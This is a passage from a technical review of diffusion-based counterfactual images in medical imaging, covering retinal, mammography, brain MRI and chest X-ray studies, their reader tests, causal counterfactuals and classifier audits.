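where h is the gradient of the distance from the original photograph. The weight c sets how hard the classifier pushes towards the disease, and λ how strongly the original holds the picture back. The method repeats these steps until no noise remains, which takes just over a minute per photograph.

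The reason for using a log-probability is Bayes' rule:

log p(x | disease) = log p(x) + log p(disease | x) − log p(disease)

The last term does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of the first term, and the classifier supplies the gradient of the second. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that everything specific to the target class would have to come from the classifier. But such a model still learns which features occur together, such as the fluid and grain at the imaginary hospital, and may add one when the classifier's gradient adds the other.

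Dividing g by its length lets the same weights work for different images and classifiers. It also keeps the push from weakening as the classifier becomes more certain, so the picture can keep gaining lesions after it crosses the decision boundary.

The weight λ limits this, and its value affects what the patient sees. At 0.7, 4.1% of healthy photographs were still not classified as diseased after editing, and 27.0% of diseased ones were still not classified as healthy. At 0.3, these failure rates fell to 0% and 6.0%, and the added lesions were larger, sharper and more numerous. At 0.2, the blood vessels changed too. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5 by looking at the results. The number of lesions in the picture therefore depends partly on a design choice, and a patient should not read it as a forecast.

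### Why an ordinary classifier's gradient adds so little

When an ordinary classifier guided the process, photographs of healthy retinas often gained only faint lesions or none, because the gradient produced invisible, adversarial changes instead.

Some arithmetic shows why this is easy. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose that the classifier's score depends on each of them with a weight of 0.001, positive or negative. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is too small to see, but changing every number by that much in the direction that raises the score adds 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2. If the score is in log odds, this can take a probability from 27% to 73%. A visible lesion that changes 100 of the numbers by 0.5 is a slightly larger change in Euclidean distance, but it raises the score by at most 0.05. Following the gradient therefore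 produces the invisible change, which raises the score more for the same distance.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the effect on everyday photographs. Guided only by ConvNeXt, an accurate ordinary classifier, the method produced pictures that ConvNeXt assigned to the target class about 83% of the time. Four other trained classifiers put only 1% to 20% of the same pictures in that class, so most of the changes worked only on ConvNeXt.

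*Adversarial training* makes a classifier less sensitive to such changes. For each training image x, it looks for a small perturbation δ that disturbs the classifier's output as much as possible, and it penalises the disturbance. Ilanchezian and colleagues use a method called TRADES, whose loss has the form

cross-entropy(x, correct label) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct diagnoses. The second, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the original and perturbed images. In the arithmetic example, training would shrink the many small weights, because together they let an invisible change move the output. The classifier would have to rely more on features that take a large, coordinated change to alter, such as lesions. A robust classifier's gradient therefore tends to look meaningful.

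This robustness lowers balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes) from 80.7% for the ordinary classifier to 74.4% for the robust one. A hospital could use the robust classifier for diagnosis, so the pictures would not need a second one, but the diagnoses would miss more disease or include more false alarms.

### The cone method

Augustin and colleagues combine the two gradients so that they can explain the ordinary classifier with help from a robust one. Let v be the ordinary classifier's gradient and w the robust classifier's. Picture a cone around v that contains every direction within 30° of it. If w lies inside the cone, the method uses w unchanged. Otherwise, it tilts w towards v until it reaches the edge of the cone, where the direction is

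u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · n

Here n is the part of w perpendicular to v, scaled to length 1. If v points right and w points up, u is (0.87, 0.5). A small step along u still raises the ordinary classifier's log-probability, at 87% of the rate of a step along v. Augustin and colleagues keep the angle at 30° so that the direction stays close to the gradient of the classifier they want to explain.

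The changes that the robust classifier contributes also make the picture less faithful to the ordinary classifier. Since n is at right angles to v, a small step from that point along n barely changes the ordinary classifier's score.

Those changes seem to include most of the visible lesions. Ilanchezian and colleagues saw no signs of disease in healthy photographs edited with cones of 1°, 5° or 15°. Clear lesions appeared at larger angles, which gave the robust classifier more influence. The ordinary classifier may also respond to lesions, since its own gradient sometimes produced faint ones, but the vivid lesions in the final pictures make its contribution to the explanation look larger than it is.

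For removing lesions, however, the ordinary classifier's gradient was enough to make a diseased photograph look healthy, even with a narrow cone. The robust classifier is therefore less of a concern here, but the diffusion model might still smooth lesions away by itself. Adding noise to diseased photographs and then removing it without any classifier would show how many lesions disappear anyway.

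### How much the explained classifier matters

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, 2023) measured the angle between the ordinary and robust gradients while the cone method edited 100 everyday images. The angle exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases, so the method almost always had to use the edge of the cone. They also found that pictures made with the robust classifier alone looked much like those made with both classifiers, and concluded that the changes cannot be attributed solely to the classifier being explained.

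Väth and colleagues ran a more direct check by having the method explain a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A faithful picture should therefore show no meaningful change. The random network assigned none of the edited pictures to the target class, but five trained classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of them to it. Without the cone, these shares fell to between 0% and 4%, so the recognisable features had come from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any picture that does not change the explained classifier's output. This would have removed every picture made for the random network, but it would not remove a picture in which an invisible pattern changes the ordinary classifier's output while the robust classifier supplies the lesions.

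There is some evidence on the other side. When Augustin and colleagues guided their method with the robust classifier alone, it added text to pictures whose target was a Granny Smith apple, a shortcut the classifier had learned from its training data. The text did not appear when they used the cone to explain two ordinary classifiers, so the explained classifier does influence the picture. They also swapped in different robust classifiers, and the pictures varied little, about as much as when only the random noise changes. The choice of robust classifier therefore seems to matter little, but robust classifiers trained on the same images may all add the same features.

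All these experiments used everyday photographs. The ordinary and robust retinal classifiers were trained on images of the same eyes and may agree more often. Repeating the random-network check on retinal images would show how many lesions appear when the classifier supposedly being explained has learned nothing about the disease.

Farid and colleagues avoid the second classifier by using a diffusion model trained with class labels. For each patch of the image, they compare the explained classifier's gradient with the direction the diffusion model itself would take towards the target. If the two differ by more than about 50°, they set the classifier's gradient for that patch to zero. The guidance towards the target then comes only from the explained classifier. However, the filter can hide a shortcut from a clinician looking for one if the diffusion model does not associate that shortcut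 with the disease.

### Ten readers look for the generated photograph

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work on eye disease took part in the main test of realism. Each trial showed two real photographs and one generated image for up to 20 seconds, all three healthy or all three with retinopathy. The reader had to pick out the generated one, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Each reader completed 80 trials, half with images from the diffusion method and half with images from an older method that edits the pixels along a robust classifier's gradient without a generator.

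Readers identified the diffusion pictures in 36.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Ophthalmologists identified the older method's pictures 90.4% of the time, and AI researchers 80.6%. The older method had covered some lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels and drawn waves around others. Classifiers guide both methods, so the gain in realism must come largely from the diffusion model, which contains no information about the classifier.

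A result close to chance is strong evidence of realism, but it doesn't prove that the pictures are indistinguishable from real ones. If readers recognised some pictures and guessed the rest, the upper end of the interval would mean that they recognised about 12% of the pictures. The readers also saw a selected set, because Ilanchezian and colleagues had excluded both originals that the classifier got wrong and edited pictures that did not reach a probability of 0.5 for the target.

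The same groups of readers, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, then looked at optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The test had 80 trials, 20 for each of four classes: healthy; choroidal neovascularisation (CNV), in which abnormal vessels grow under the retina; drusen, deposits beneath the retina; and diabetic macular oedema (DME), in which fluid collects near the centre of the retina. Ophthalmologists did better than chance for every class and picked out 66.7% of the generated healthy scans.

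The table gives odds ratios for finding the generated image. The odds are the number of correct picks divided by the number of wrong ones. A ratio above 1 means readers found the first kind of image more easily, or the first group of readers did better.

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | | |
| Older method compared with diffusion | 12.03 | 8.45–17.40 |
| Healthy compared with retinopathy | 1.82 | 1.30–2.57 |
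| AI researchers compared with ophthalmologists | 0.66 | 0.47–0.94 |
| **OCT scans** | | |
| Healthy compared with CNV | 2.23 | 1.49–3.37 |
| Drusen compared with CNV | 1.72 | 1.15–2.58 |
| DME compared with CNV | 1.09 | 0.73–1.63 |
| AI researchers compared with ophthalmologists | 0.44 | 0.33–0.60 |

The ratios for healthy photographs and for reader groups pool both methods. On the diffusion photographs alone, ophthalmologists and AI researchers were both close to chance, so expertise mainly helped with the older method's pictures. Expertise helped more on the OCT scans, where generated drusen formed waves that were too regular. More subtly, in the healthy scans the method had filled cavities with normal-looking tissue without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

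This fault shows how a faithful picture can score poorly on a test of realism. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to separate healthy from diseased scans by texture and to ignore thickness. If so, a faithful picture should leave thickness unchanged, because changing it would not affect the output. Alternatively, the diffusion model may be poor at changing thickness, or the penalty for moving away from the original may have prevented the change. Readers cannot distinguish these causes by looking at the picture, but they could do so by changing only the thickness in a scan and running the classifier again.

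An edited image can also look realistic because it has barely changed. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 machine-learning researchers to judge 44 edited everyday photographs from each of three methods. One method's pictures looked realistic in 52.2% of judgements, the most of the three, but showed meaningful features of the target class in only 38.7%, the fewest. The new diffusion method's pictures looked realistic in 34.7% and showed meaningful features in 62.0%. When the method with the most realistic pictures tried to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, 80% of judges found the result realistic and 20% found it meaningful, because the animal had hardly changed. A near-copy of a healthy retina would likewise pass the odd-one-out test, and an adversarial change could make it fool the classifier too.

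### Whether ophthalmologists recognise the disease

Ilanchezian and colleagues' second experiment would detect such a copy. They asked five ophthalmologists to grade 40 photographs as healthy or as having retinopathy serious enough for referral. Twenty photographs were real, ten healthy and ten diseased. The other 20 were generated, ten for each class, and a grade on these counted as correct if it matched the class the method had aimed for. If the edits had no clinical meaning, the ophthalmologists would do worse on the generated photographs.

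Ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly. The odds ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.65 (p = 0.6). They evidently recognised the intended diagnosis in many generated pictures, whether a healthy photograph had been altered to show disease or a diseased one to look healthy. It is less certain that they did so as reliably as with real photographs. If their accuracy on real photographs is taken as 81%, the interval is compatible with an accuracy of about 64% to 88% on generated ones.

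The choice of photographs also matters because each generated one had already fooled more than five readers in the first experiment. This is a fairly weak filter, since even readers who guess miss two thirds of the generated photographs. The paper also describes most of the real diseased photographs as mild or moderate, but elsewhere counts mild retinopathy as not needing referral, so some of the errors on real photographs may come from the labels.

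The method also worked much better for early disease. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used classifiers with five grades, pictures meant to show the two most advanced grades usually gained only a few scattered bleeds, and the ordinary classifier gave the intended grade a probability below 0.25. Only 480 of the 46,921 photographs in the main training set showed those grades. A picture made this way to show a patient "severe" disease might look perfectly real but depict something much milder.

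The grading experiment tests whether doctors read the picture as intended, which matters for teaching and for talking to patients, but it doesn't show what the classifier relies on. An ophthalmologist would still grade the picture as diseased if the lesions had come from the robust classifier and an invisible pattern had changed the ordinary classifier's prediction.

### Mammograms edited without a classifier

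One mammography study separates realism from faithfulness completely, because no classifier guided its pictures. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms. Radiologists had drawn a box around each lesion in the other mammograms, and the model filled that box with healthy tissue while the rest of the image stayed the same. The researchers wanted the pictures as extra training data, to help classifiers miss fewer cancers.

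One radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these pictures and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The radiologist scored each image from 1 to 5, first on whether the whole image could be a real mammogram and then on whether the tissue in the box looked healthy. Real and generated images mostly received 2 or 3 for realism and 3 or 4 for healthy tissue, with the generated ones scoring slightly lower on both.

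The real mammograms' low marks show why such a test needs real images for comparison. The radiologist complained of low contrast and cropped breasts in the original dataset, so a generated picture's score of 2 might reflect the scan it started from. In a further review, six radiologists rated 100 generated pictures and no real ones, with two or three ratings for each picture. They gave lower marks when the replaced area was larger. These ratings help compare the generated pictures with one another but do not show how far they fall short of real mammograms.

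Ratings are also a weaker test than the retinal odd-one-out task. A reader can give two images a 3 and still be able to tell which is generated, and one reader's rating habits may not be typical. Whole-image ratings also favor this method because most of each picture is the untouched original. The Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, has the same problem. It was 10.1 for whole images and 37.7 for the edited patches alone, although scores for such different crops are only roughly comparable.

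Even a perfect score from every radiologist would not measure faithfulness, because the pictures were made without reference to any classifier's decision. The pictures could still be used to test a classifier. If its cancer score stayed high after the lesion was removed, it would probably be relying on something outside the box. Garcia and colleagues chose not to compare scores for matched pairs, arguing that such a comparison shows little about what a classifier has learned. Their caution is reasonable, since the classifier might react to traces of the editing. Filling boxes of the same size in healthy mammograms would measure that reaction, and subtracting it would give an estimate of the lesion's own effect on the score.

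## Images edited to show a stated hypothesis

Garcia and colleagues removed lesions from mammograms without using a classifier, to get extra training data. Other systems without a classifier are meant for clinicians, who state a hypothesis as a label or in words, and a generator redraws the patient's scan to match it. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) distinguishes such what-if images from counterfactual explanations of a given classifier. Some of the papers below blur this distinction by presenting their images as explanations of a classifier that wasn't used to generate them.

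### Guidance without a classifier

The retinal method steered its diffusion model with a classifier's gradient. *Classifier-free guidance* gets a similar push from the diffusion model itself. Training sometimes replaces the label with a blank, so that one network learns to predict the noise in an image both with the label c and without any label (∅). To draw an image, the method combines the two predictions:

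ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t, ∅)

The formula exaggerates the difference the label makes to the predicted noise. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, setting w to 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9.

By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions is proportional to the gradient of log p(c | x_t), apart from the sign. Guidance therefore does follow a classifier, but one that exists only implicitly inside the generator. In theory, the finished images come from a distribution proportional to

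p(x) · p(c | x)^(1 + w)

Strong guidance makes the generator favour textbook cases over ordinary ones. Suppose two brain scans are equally common, and the implicit classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for Alzheimer's disease. When the generator is prompted for Alzheimer's disease without guidance (w = 0), it is 1.5 times as likely to produce the first scan as the second. With w = 3, it is about five times as likely.

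In *Controllable Counterfactual Generation for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this technique to edit a brain MRI with an unknown label so that it shows a hypothesized class, either Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition. To keep the patient's anatomy, they also run the original scan, with noise added, through the same network. At each step, the network can use features of the original to generate the new image, which is called attention injection.

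The training scans came from one phase of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, and the test scans came from 364 people in the next. The main measure was the Fréchet inception distance, computed on features from the study's own diagnostic classifier. Scans redrawn as Alzheimer's were at a distance of 19.7 from real Alzheimer's scans and 126.6 from real healthy ones. Scans redrawn as healthy were 18.5 from real healthy scans and 46.4 from real Alzheimer's scans. A competing diffusion method preserved the original scans better, but its "healthy" scans were closer to real Alzheimer's scans than to real healthy ones.

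Liu and colleagues present w as a setting that clinicians can adjust, with higher values giving a larger class difference and less similarity to the patient. Their results show the opposite. As w rises from 1 to 6, similarity to the original increases slightly, and the distance between real healthy scans and scans redrawn to show Alzheimer's falls from 163.6 to 58.0. These results also contradict the theory, so either the table or the description is probably wrong.

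The redrawn brains had larger ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) and a smaller hippocampus, as expected in Alzheimer's disease. Liu and colleagues offer the difference between the original and redrawn scans as an explanation of their classifier's prediction. But they trained that classifier separately and used it only to evaluate the finished scans, and they do not report how often redrawing a scan changed its output. The smaller hippocampus is evidence that the generator has learned something about the disease, though the classifier might be using something else.

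### Chest X-rays drawn from a prompt

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state the hypothesis in words. It takes Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, and trains its denoising network further on CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. The dataset has only yes-or-no labels, so *PRISM* turns each set of labels into a caption such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". To edit an X-ray, the user changes its description, for instance from "severe pleural effusion" to "no finding". The training captions never mention severity, so the effect of the word "severe" must come mostly from the model's earlier training on everyday images and text.

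Kumar and colleagues' main numerical comparison is of edits that remove medical devices. PRISM's edits changed the average pixel less than those of GANterfactual, the CycleGAN method of Mertes and colleagues (0.031 against 0.091). PRISM's edits also shifted a classifier's prediction more (0.845 against 0.781), but Kumar and colleagues used a different classifier for each method, so these two figures are not comparable. They also used an image-and-text model to compare the direction of each edit's change with the change of wording, and discarded edits that matched too poorly.

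When Kumar and colleagues added PRISM's pictures to a classifier's training data, its accuracy on effusion rose from 80% to 88%. They take this as a sign of greater robustness. However, the test X-rays came from the same dataset, so any link between devices and disease in the training data was probably in the test data too.

One of their examples shows how a claim about the patient differs from a claim about a classifier. A patient has an effusion and a medical device. An edit guided by a biased classifier leaves the diseased area unchanged, yet the classifier now classifies the X-ray as healthy because it associates effusion with the device. PRISM removes the fluid and keeps the device. Kumar and colleagues count the classifier-guided edit as a failure. It does fail to show the patient without an effusion, but it accurately reflects the classifier's shortcut, which PRISM's more sensible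 picture would hide. Havaei, one of the paper's authors, writes in a blog post also titled *PRISM* that subtracting the two images highlights areas "the model associated with the disease", where "the model" can only mean the generator.

### Adding a written explanation or a mask

Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Counterfactual Generation via Multimodal Autoregression*, object that such images come without an explanation of what changed. Their model, ProgEmu, produces both an altered X-ray and a text describing the alteration. It represents images and text as sequences of tokens, with 4,096 tokens per image, and predicts them one at a time, starting with the new X-ray and then moving to the text.

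Their dataset contains 11,439 pairs of X-rays from 7,388 patients, with the X-rays in each pair taken within 100 days of each other. GPT-4 compared each pair's radiology reports and wrote both a prompt, such as "New small left pleural effusion", and a description of the visible changes. On the 760 pairs kept for testing, Ma and colleagues ran a disease classifier on each generated X-ray and compared its output with the findings in the real follow-up report. ProgEmu had the best F1 score (0.891), but BiomedJourney, an earlier system, had a higher AUC (0.839, against 0.792 for ProgEmu). ProgEmu also had the lowest Fréchet distance (29.2, against 36.6 for BiomedJourney).

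GPT-4 wrote the prompt from the follow-up report, so the prompt already described what the patient had developed. A good score against the real follow-up scan therefore shows that ProgEmu can draw the changes described in the prompt, but not that it can predict them.

The text scores have a similar weakness. They measure how much ProgEmu's wording overlaps with GPT-4's, so a fluent description of a shrinking effusion would score well even if the generated X-ray still contained all the fluid. Ma and colleagues show an example in which the phrase about the lung's lower corner is linked, inside the model, to that part of the picture, but one example doesn't show that the text usually describes the picture. It is also unclear whether one model has to produce both, since a variant with separate networks for image and text, twice the size in total, scored higher on two of three measures of wording.

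Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis*, address edits that spread into healthy parts of the image. Diffusion models use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the image draws on other parts and on each word of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues restrict the weights between image parts to an outline of the organs. For words that name a disease, they strengthen the weights in the target region:

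A′ = A · (1 + 1.5 · Ω)

where Ω is close to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If 60% of the attention to "effusion" was already in the right place, this raises the share to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.4), or 79%.

On X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the method scored higher than ProgEmu for confidence in the target disease (0.709 against 0.701) and alignment with the prompt (0.870 against 0.866). ProgEmu kept closer to the original image (a perceptual distance of 0.17 against 0.18) and had the lower Fréchet distance (28.4 against 29.0). Zhang and colleagues call their overall performance the best, but the margins are tiny and they give no error bars. Their comparison of components is more convincing. Removing the disease-word weighting lowered confidence from 0.71 to 0.66, and removing the organ outline lowered structural similarity to the original from 0.80 to 0.76.

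The prompt determines the target region. If the clinician writes "left pleural effusion", the fluid appears on the left because she asked for it there.

### Why the picture does not support the diagnosis

A convincing picture of this patient with an effusion may feel like a reason to believe in the effusion. Whether it is one depends on its likelihood ratio, the quantity whose logarithm is the weight of evidence. Let E be the event that the system produces a convincing picture. The ratio is

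P(E | effusion) / P(E | no effusion)

If the generator succeeds for 95% of patients with an effusion and 95% of those without, the ratio is 1, and a 20% probability of effusion before the clinician sees the picture is still 20% afterwards. Making the picture more realistic does not change this, because a better generator raises both percentages. Even a generator that succeeded for 99% of patients with an effusion and 90% of those without would have a ratio of only 1.1, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 22%.

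The target ratio for the systems above is 1. A tool that draws a stated hypothesis is supposed to work whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The clinician can still use the edited image to decide where to look. If it shows a blunted angle at the base of the left lung, she can check the original X-ray to see whether that angle is already slightly blunt, but the evidence then comes from the original.

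The size of the edit might be informative even where the edited picture is not. An X-ray that already shows fluid should need little change to match "effusion" and more to match "no effusion". Suppose, using invented figures, that "effusion" needs the smaller edit in 70% of patients with an effusion and 20% of patients without one. A smaller edit towards "effusion" would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and would raise the probability of an effusion from 20% to 47%. Researchers would have to estimate the real figures on patients with known diagnoses.

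Raw edit size is a biased way to compare rival diagnoses. An enlarged heart covers far more pixels than a small nodule, so the nodule would need the smaller edit and be favoured in almost every patient. Each edit would have to be judged against the usual edit size for that disease, at a fixed guidance strength. This would amount to a new classifier, which should be tested against an ordinary one.

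Liu and colleagues come close to the necessary experiment. They show an image of one patient with Alzheimer's disease redrawn both as Alzheimer's and as healthy, with maps of the changes, but only to illustrate guidance strength. Liu's, Kumar's and Zhang's groups all measure how much the edited image differs from the original, but they use this to check that the patient is still recognisable, not as evidence for a diagnosis. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* points out that such measures often favour images that have hardly changed.

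### Causal counterfactuals

A prompt does not specify what should stay the same. Should a patient with an effusion also look older, or as if she had been too ill to stand for the X-ray? *Structural causal models*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, make the modeller answer such questions in advance. The modeller draws a graph of what causes what and learns a function for each variable. For the image x, this has the form

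x = f(pa, r)

where pa stands for the image's recorded causes (its parents in the graph) and r for everything else that makes this patient's scan what it is.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. *Abduction* infers r from the scan and its recorded causes, *action* changes a cause, and *prediction* redraws the image with the new cause and the same r.

At the imaginary hospital, let e be 1 if the patient has an effusion and p be 1 if staff used the portable scanner. Suppose the image follows

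fluid = 0.5e + r₁ and grain = 0.5p + r₂

The clinician's patient has no effusion, a standard X-ray, and values of 0.1 for both fluid and grain. Abduction gives r₁ = r₂ = 0.1. Setting e to 1 raises fluid to 0.6 and leaves grain at 0.1. The edited image correctly shows the patient with an effusion, but the hospital's classifier still outputs "no effusion" because it ignores fluid. Setting p to 1 instead raises grain to 0.6, and the output changes to "effusion". The model that edits the image can therefore show the disease or reveal the classifier's reliance on grain, provided somebody recorded which scanner was used.

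The answer also depends on the graph. If the graph has an arrow from e to p, because patients with effusions are often too ill to leave their beds, setting e to 1 may also set p to 1 and add grain to the image.

Abduction requires knowing whether the patient has an effusion, which is what the clinician is trying to find out. Suppose another patient has a fluid value of 0.5. If he has no effusion, r₁ is 0.5, and drawing him with one raises the fluid value to 1.0. If he already has one, r₁ is 0, and drawing him with one leaves the X-ray unchanged.

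This dependence suggests a more principled source of evidence than edit size, namely how unusual the patient's other characteristics would have to be under each diagnosis. Suppose r₁ follows a bell curve across patients, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This patient's r₁ would be two standard deviations above the mean without an effusion, but only half a standard deviation below it with one. The density is therefore e^(2 − 0.125), or about 6.5, times as high with an effusion, which raises the probability of an effusion from 20% to 62%. A clinician could calculate this without generating an image.

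Real counterfactuals can't be observed, so researchers test whether a model follows rules that any correct causal model must satisfy. *Composition* means that setting a cause to the value it already has should return the same image. *Reversibility* means that changing a cause and then changing it back should return the original image. *Effectiveness* means that the new image should show the requested value, which researchers check with a separate classifier for that attribute. Singla's self-consistency loss imposed much the same conditions as composition and reversibility.

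Each rule is easy to satisfy alone. A model that always returns its input unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility, and one that replaces every patient's image with the same stock image of effusion has perfect effectiveness. A model that satisfies all three rules may still be wrong. For example, one that always added or removed fluid and grain together could pass if nobody checked the grain.

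### Attribute amplification

Editing one attribute of an image often changes others that should have stayed the same. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, studied a causal model of chest X-rays in which age, sex, race and effusion all affect the image. They found that changing one attribute also affected unrelated ones. Changing the patient's sex, for example, could alter signs of disease. They call this *attribute amplification*.

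Xia and colleagues (2024) traced this amplification to a training stage that uses classifiers to enforce the requested attributes with hard labels, meaning 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray with a mild effusion a probability of 70%. Even if the user changes only the sex, a hard label sets the target effusion score at 100%, so the fluid becomes more obvious. A soft label can take intermediate values, so the target can stay at 70%. They report that soft labels substantially reduced amplification without making the edits less effective.

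Classifier-free guidance can cause the same fault without any classifier. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that a single guidance weight strengthens every attribute in the description, including those the user did not change. On mammograms, a request for denser breast tissue also added circular skin markers, which technicians stick to the breast. Their remedy gives each group of attributes m its own weight:

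ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + Σ_m ω_m · [ε(x_t, c_m) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

where c_m contains only that group's attributes. With one group, this is the earlier formula with ω = 1 + w. In practice, they use a large weight for the attributes that should change and a small one for the rest.

Xia and colleagues (2025) measured amplification by how much more easily a classifier could identify the unchanged attributes in the edited images. When they changed the patient's sex in MIMIC-CXR images, the classifier's AUC for those attributes rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 with separate guidance weights. With an older causal generator, it rose by 9.0 points, or 5.7 with the 2024 soft labels. The method needs a list of which attributes belong together, and the weights are still chosen by trial and error.

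Amplification would distort the comparison of edit sizes, because part of each edit would have nothing to do with the diagnosis. It also affects edits made from text prompts. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which studied portraits and brain MRI, argues that text prompts alone are inadequate for counterfactuals because they do not consistently change single attributes.

### RadCF

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a system that combines causal steps with a large pretrained generator. RadCF uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move a latent code step by step along a path between an image and pure noise. To perform abduction, the system follows the path from the patient's X-ray to noise, with her actual attributes as input. It then performs prediction by following the path back with one attribute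 changed.

The generator was first trained on 223,414 X-rays from CheXpert. Xing and colleagues then adapted it to another hospital's data by training 24 million extra parameters in the flow network and adjusting the autoencoder. When trained on 5% of the new data, the adapted model changed the X-ray's view as requested in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch. The view is the direction of the beam, which is usually back-to-front (PA) for patients who can stand and front-to-back (AP) for those confined to bed.

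The table shows what happened when Xing and colleagues changed only the effusion status. Both error columns give perceptual distances, so lower is better.

| | Effusion changed as requested | Sex preserved | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.045 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Flow on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 |
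| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.017 | 0.039 |

The hierarchical autoencoder is the most effective but also makes the most unintended changes to the image. Classifiers judged its edits during one stage of training, so its high score partly measures how well it learned to produce edits that classifiers score well. RadCF better balances effectiveness against unintended changes, but about a third of its edits failed.

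That failure rate depends on which classifier checks the images. Xing and colleagues ran the same images through six other effusion classifiers, which detected the requested change in 32.0% to 47.2% of RadCF's pictures. These classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, so even perfect edits would not score 100%. The ranking of the methods hardly varied between classifiers, which supports the comparison of methods but does not help a clinician judge whether a particular picture shows an effusion.

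In another comparison on 1,000 X-rays, the general image model SDXL, given a text prompt, changed effusion status in 77.6% of cases, but the patient's sex remained recognisable in only 68.0%. A radiology generator that takes recorded attributes instead of text changed effusion status in 68.2% and preserved sex in 97.6%. The two generators differ in more than their input, so the use of a text prompt may not fully explain the difference in results.

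Even with better edits, the claim that an edited image shows how the patient would look with an effusion would depend on the graph. RadCF assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the image. Xing and colleagues admit that this is probably false in real data, and that RadCF may then fail to recover the true clinical counterfactual. They also tested whether abduction separates the patient's other characteristics from the recorded ones. For one version of the model, a simple classifier could still predict the view from the inferred noise with an AUC of 0.967, whereas clean separation would give 0.5.

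### Using a picture to test a classifier

Researchers can test a claim about a classifier without knowing how a given patient would really look with the disease. To find out whether an effusion classifier relies on the view, for example, they can change the view while keeping the disease the same, run the classifier again and see whether its diagnosis changes.

Xing and colleagues planted such a shortcut by training effusion classifiers on ten datasets with increasingly strong links between view and effusion. In the most biased dataset, 81.0% of PA films showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP films. They then used RadCF to change the view of each test X-ray.

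The share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% with the least biased classifier to 47% with the most biased. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would not have clearly revealed the bias. Ordinary alterations such as flips and colour changes had roughly the same effect at every level of bias, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any change in the image.

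RadCF may have altered some effusions when it changed the view. In the soundness tests, a classifier's effusion prediction matched the original status in only 72.6% of X-rays after a change of view, though some of the mismatches must be the classifier's own errors. Altered effusions could explain part of the 11%, but they don't explain the rise to 47% well, because the generator stayed the same and only the classifiers' training became more biased.

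In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues added X-rays edited to change the view to the biased training data. Under the strongest bias, the share of diagnoses that depended on the view fell from 59.3% to 11.5%, while the AUC on real X-rays changed little (0.703 to 0.712). Duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion lowered the share only to 46.8%. The team used different versions of the generator for training and testing so that a classifier could not pass by learning one version's quirks, although related versions may share some. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut beforehand and have a record of it for every X-ray.

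## Expert audits of what image classifiers use

Testing a classifier with RadCF requires knowing which shortcut to look for. Two research teams worked without a particular shortcut in mind: they generated altered images, asked experts to describe what had changed, and used the descriptions to work out what the classifiers respond to. Alex DeGrave, Zhuo Ran Cai and colleagues audited five melanoma classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google studied eight prediction tasks with a method called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024).

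### Five classifiers for melanoma

DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the dermatology audit in detail. The classifiers' task was to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), are smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version of it is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known classifier whose makers reported dermatologist-level performance. SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition but uses 3 networks instead of 90.

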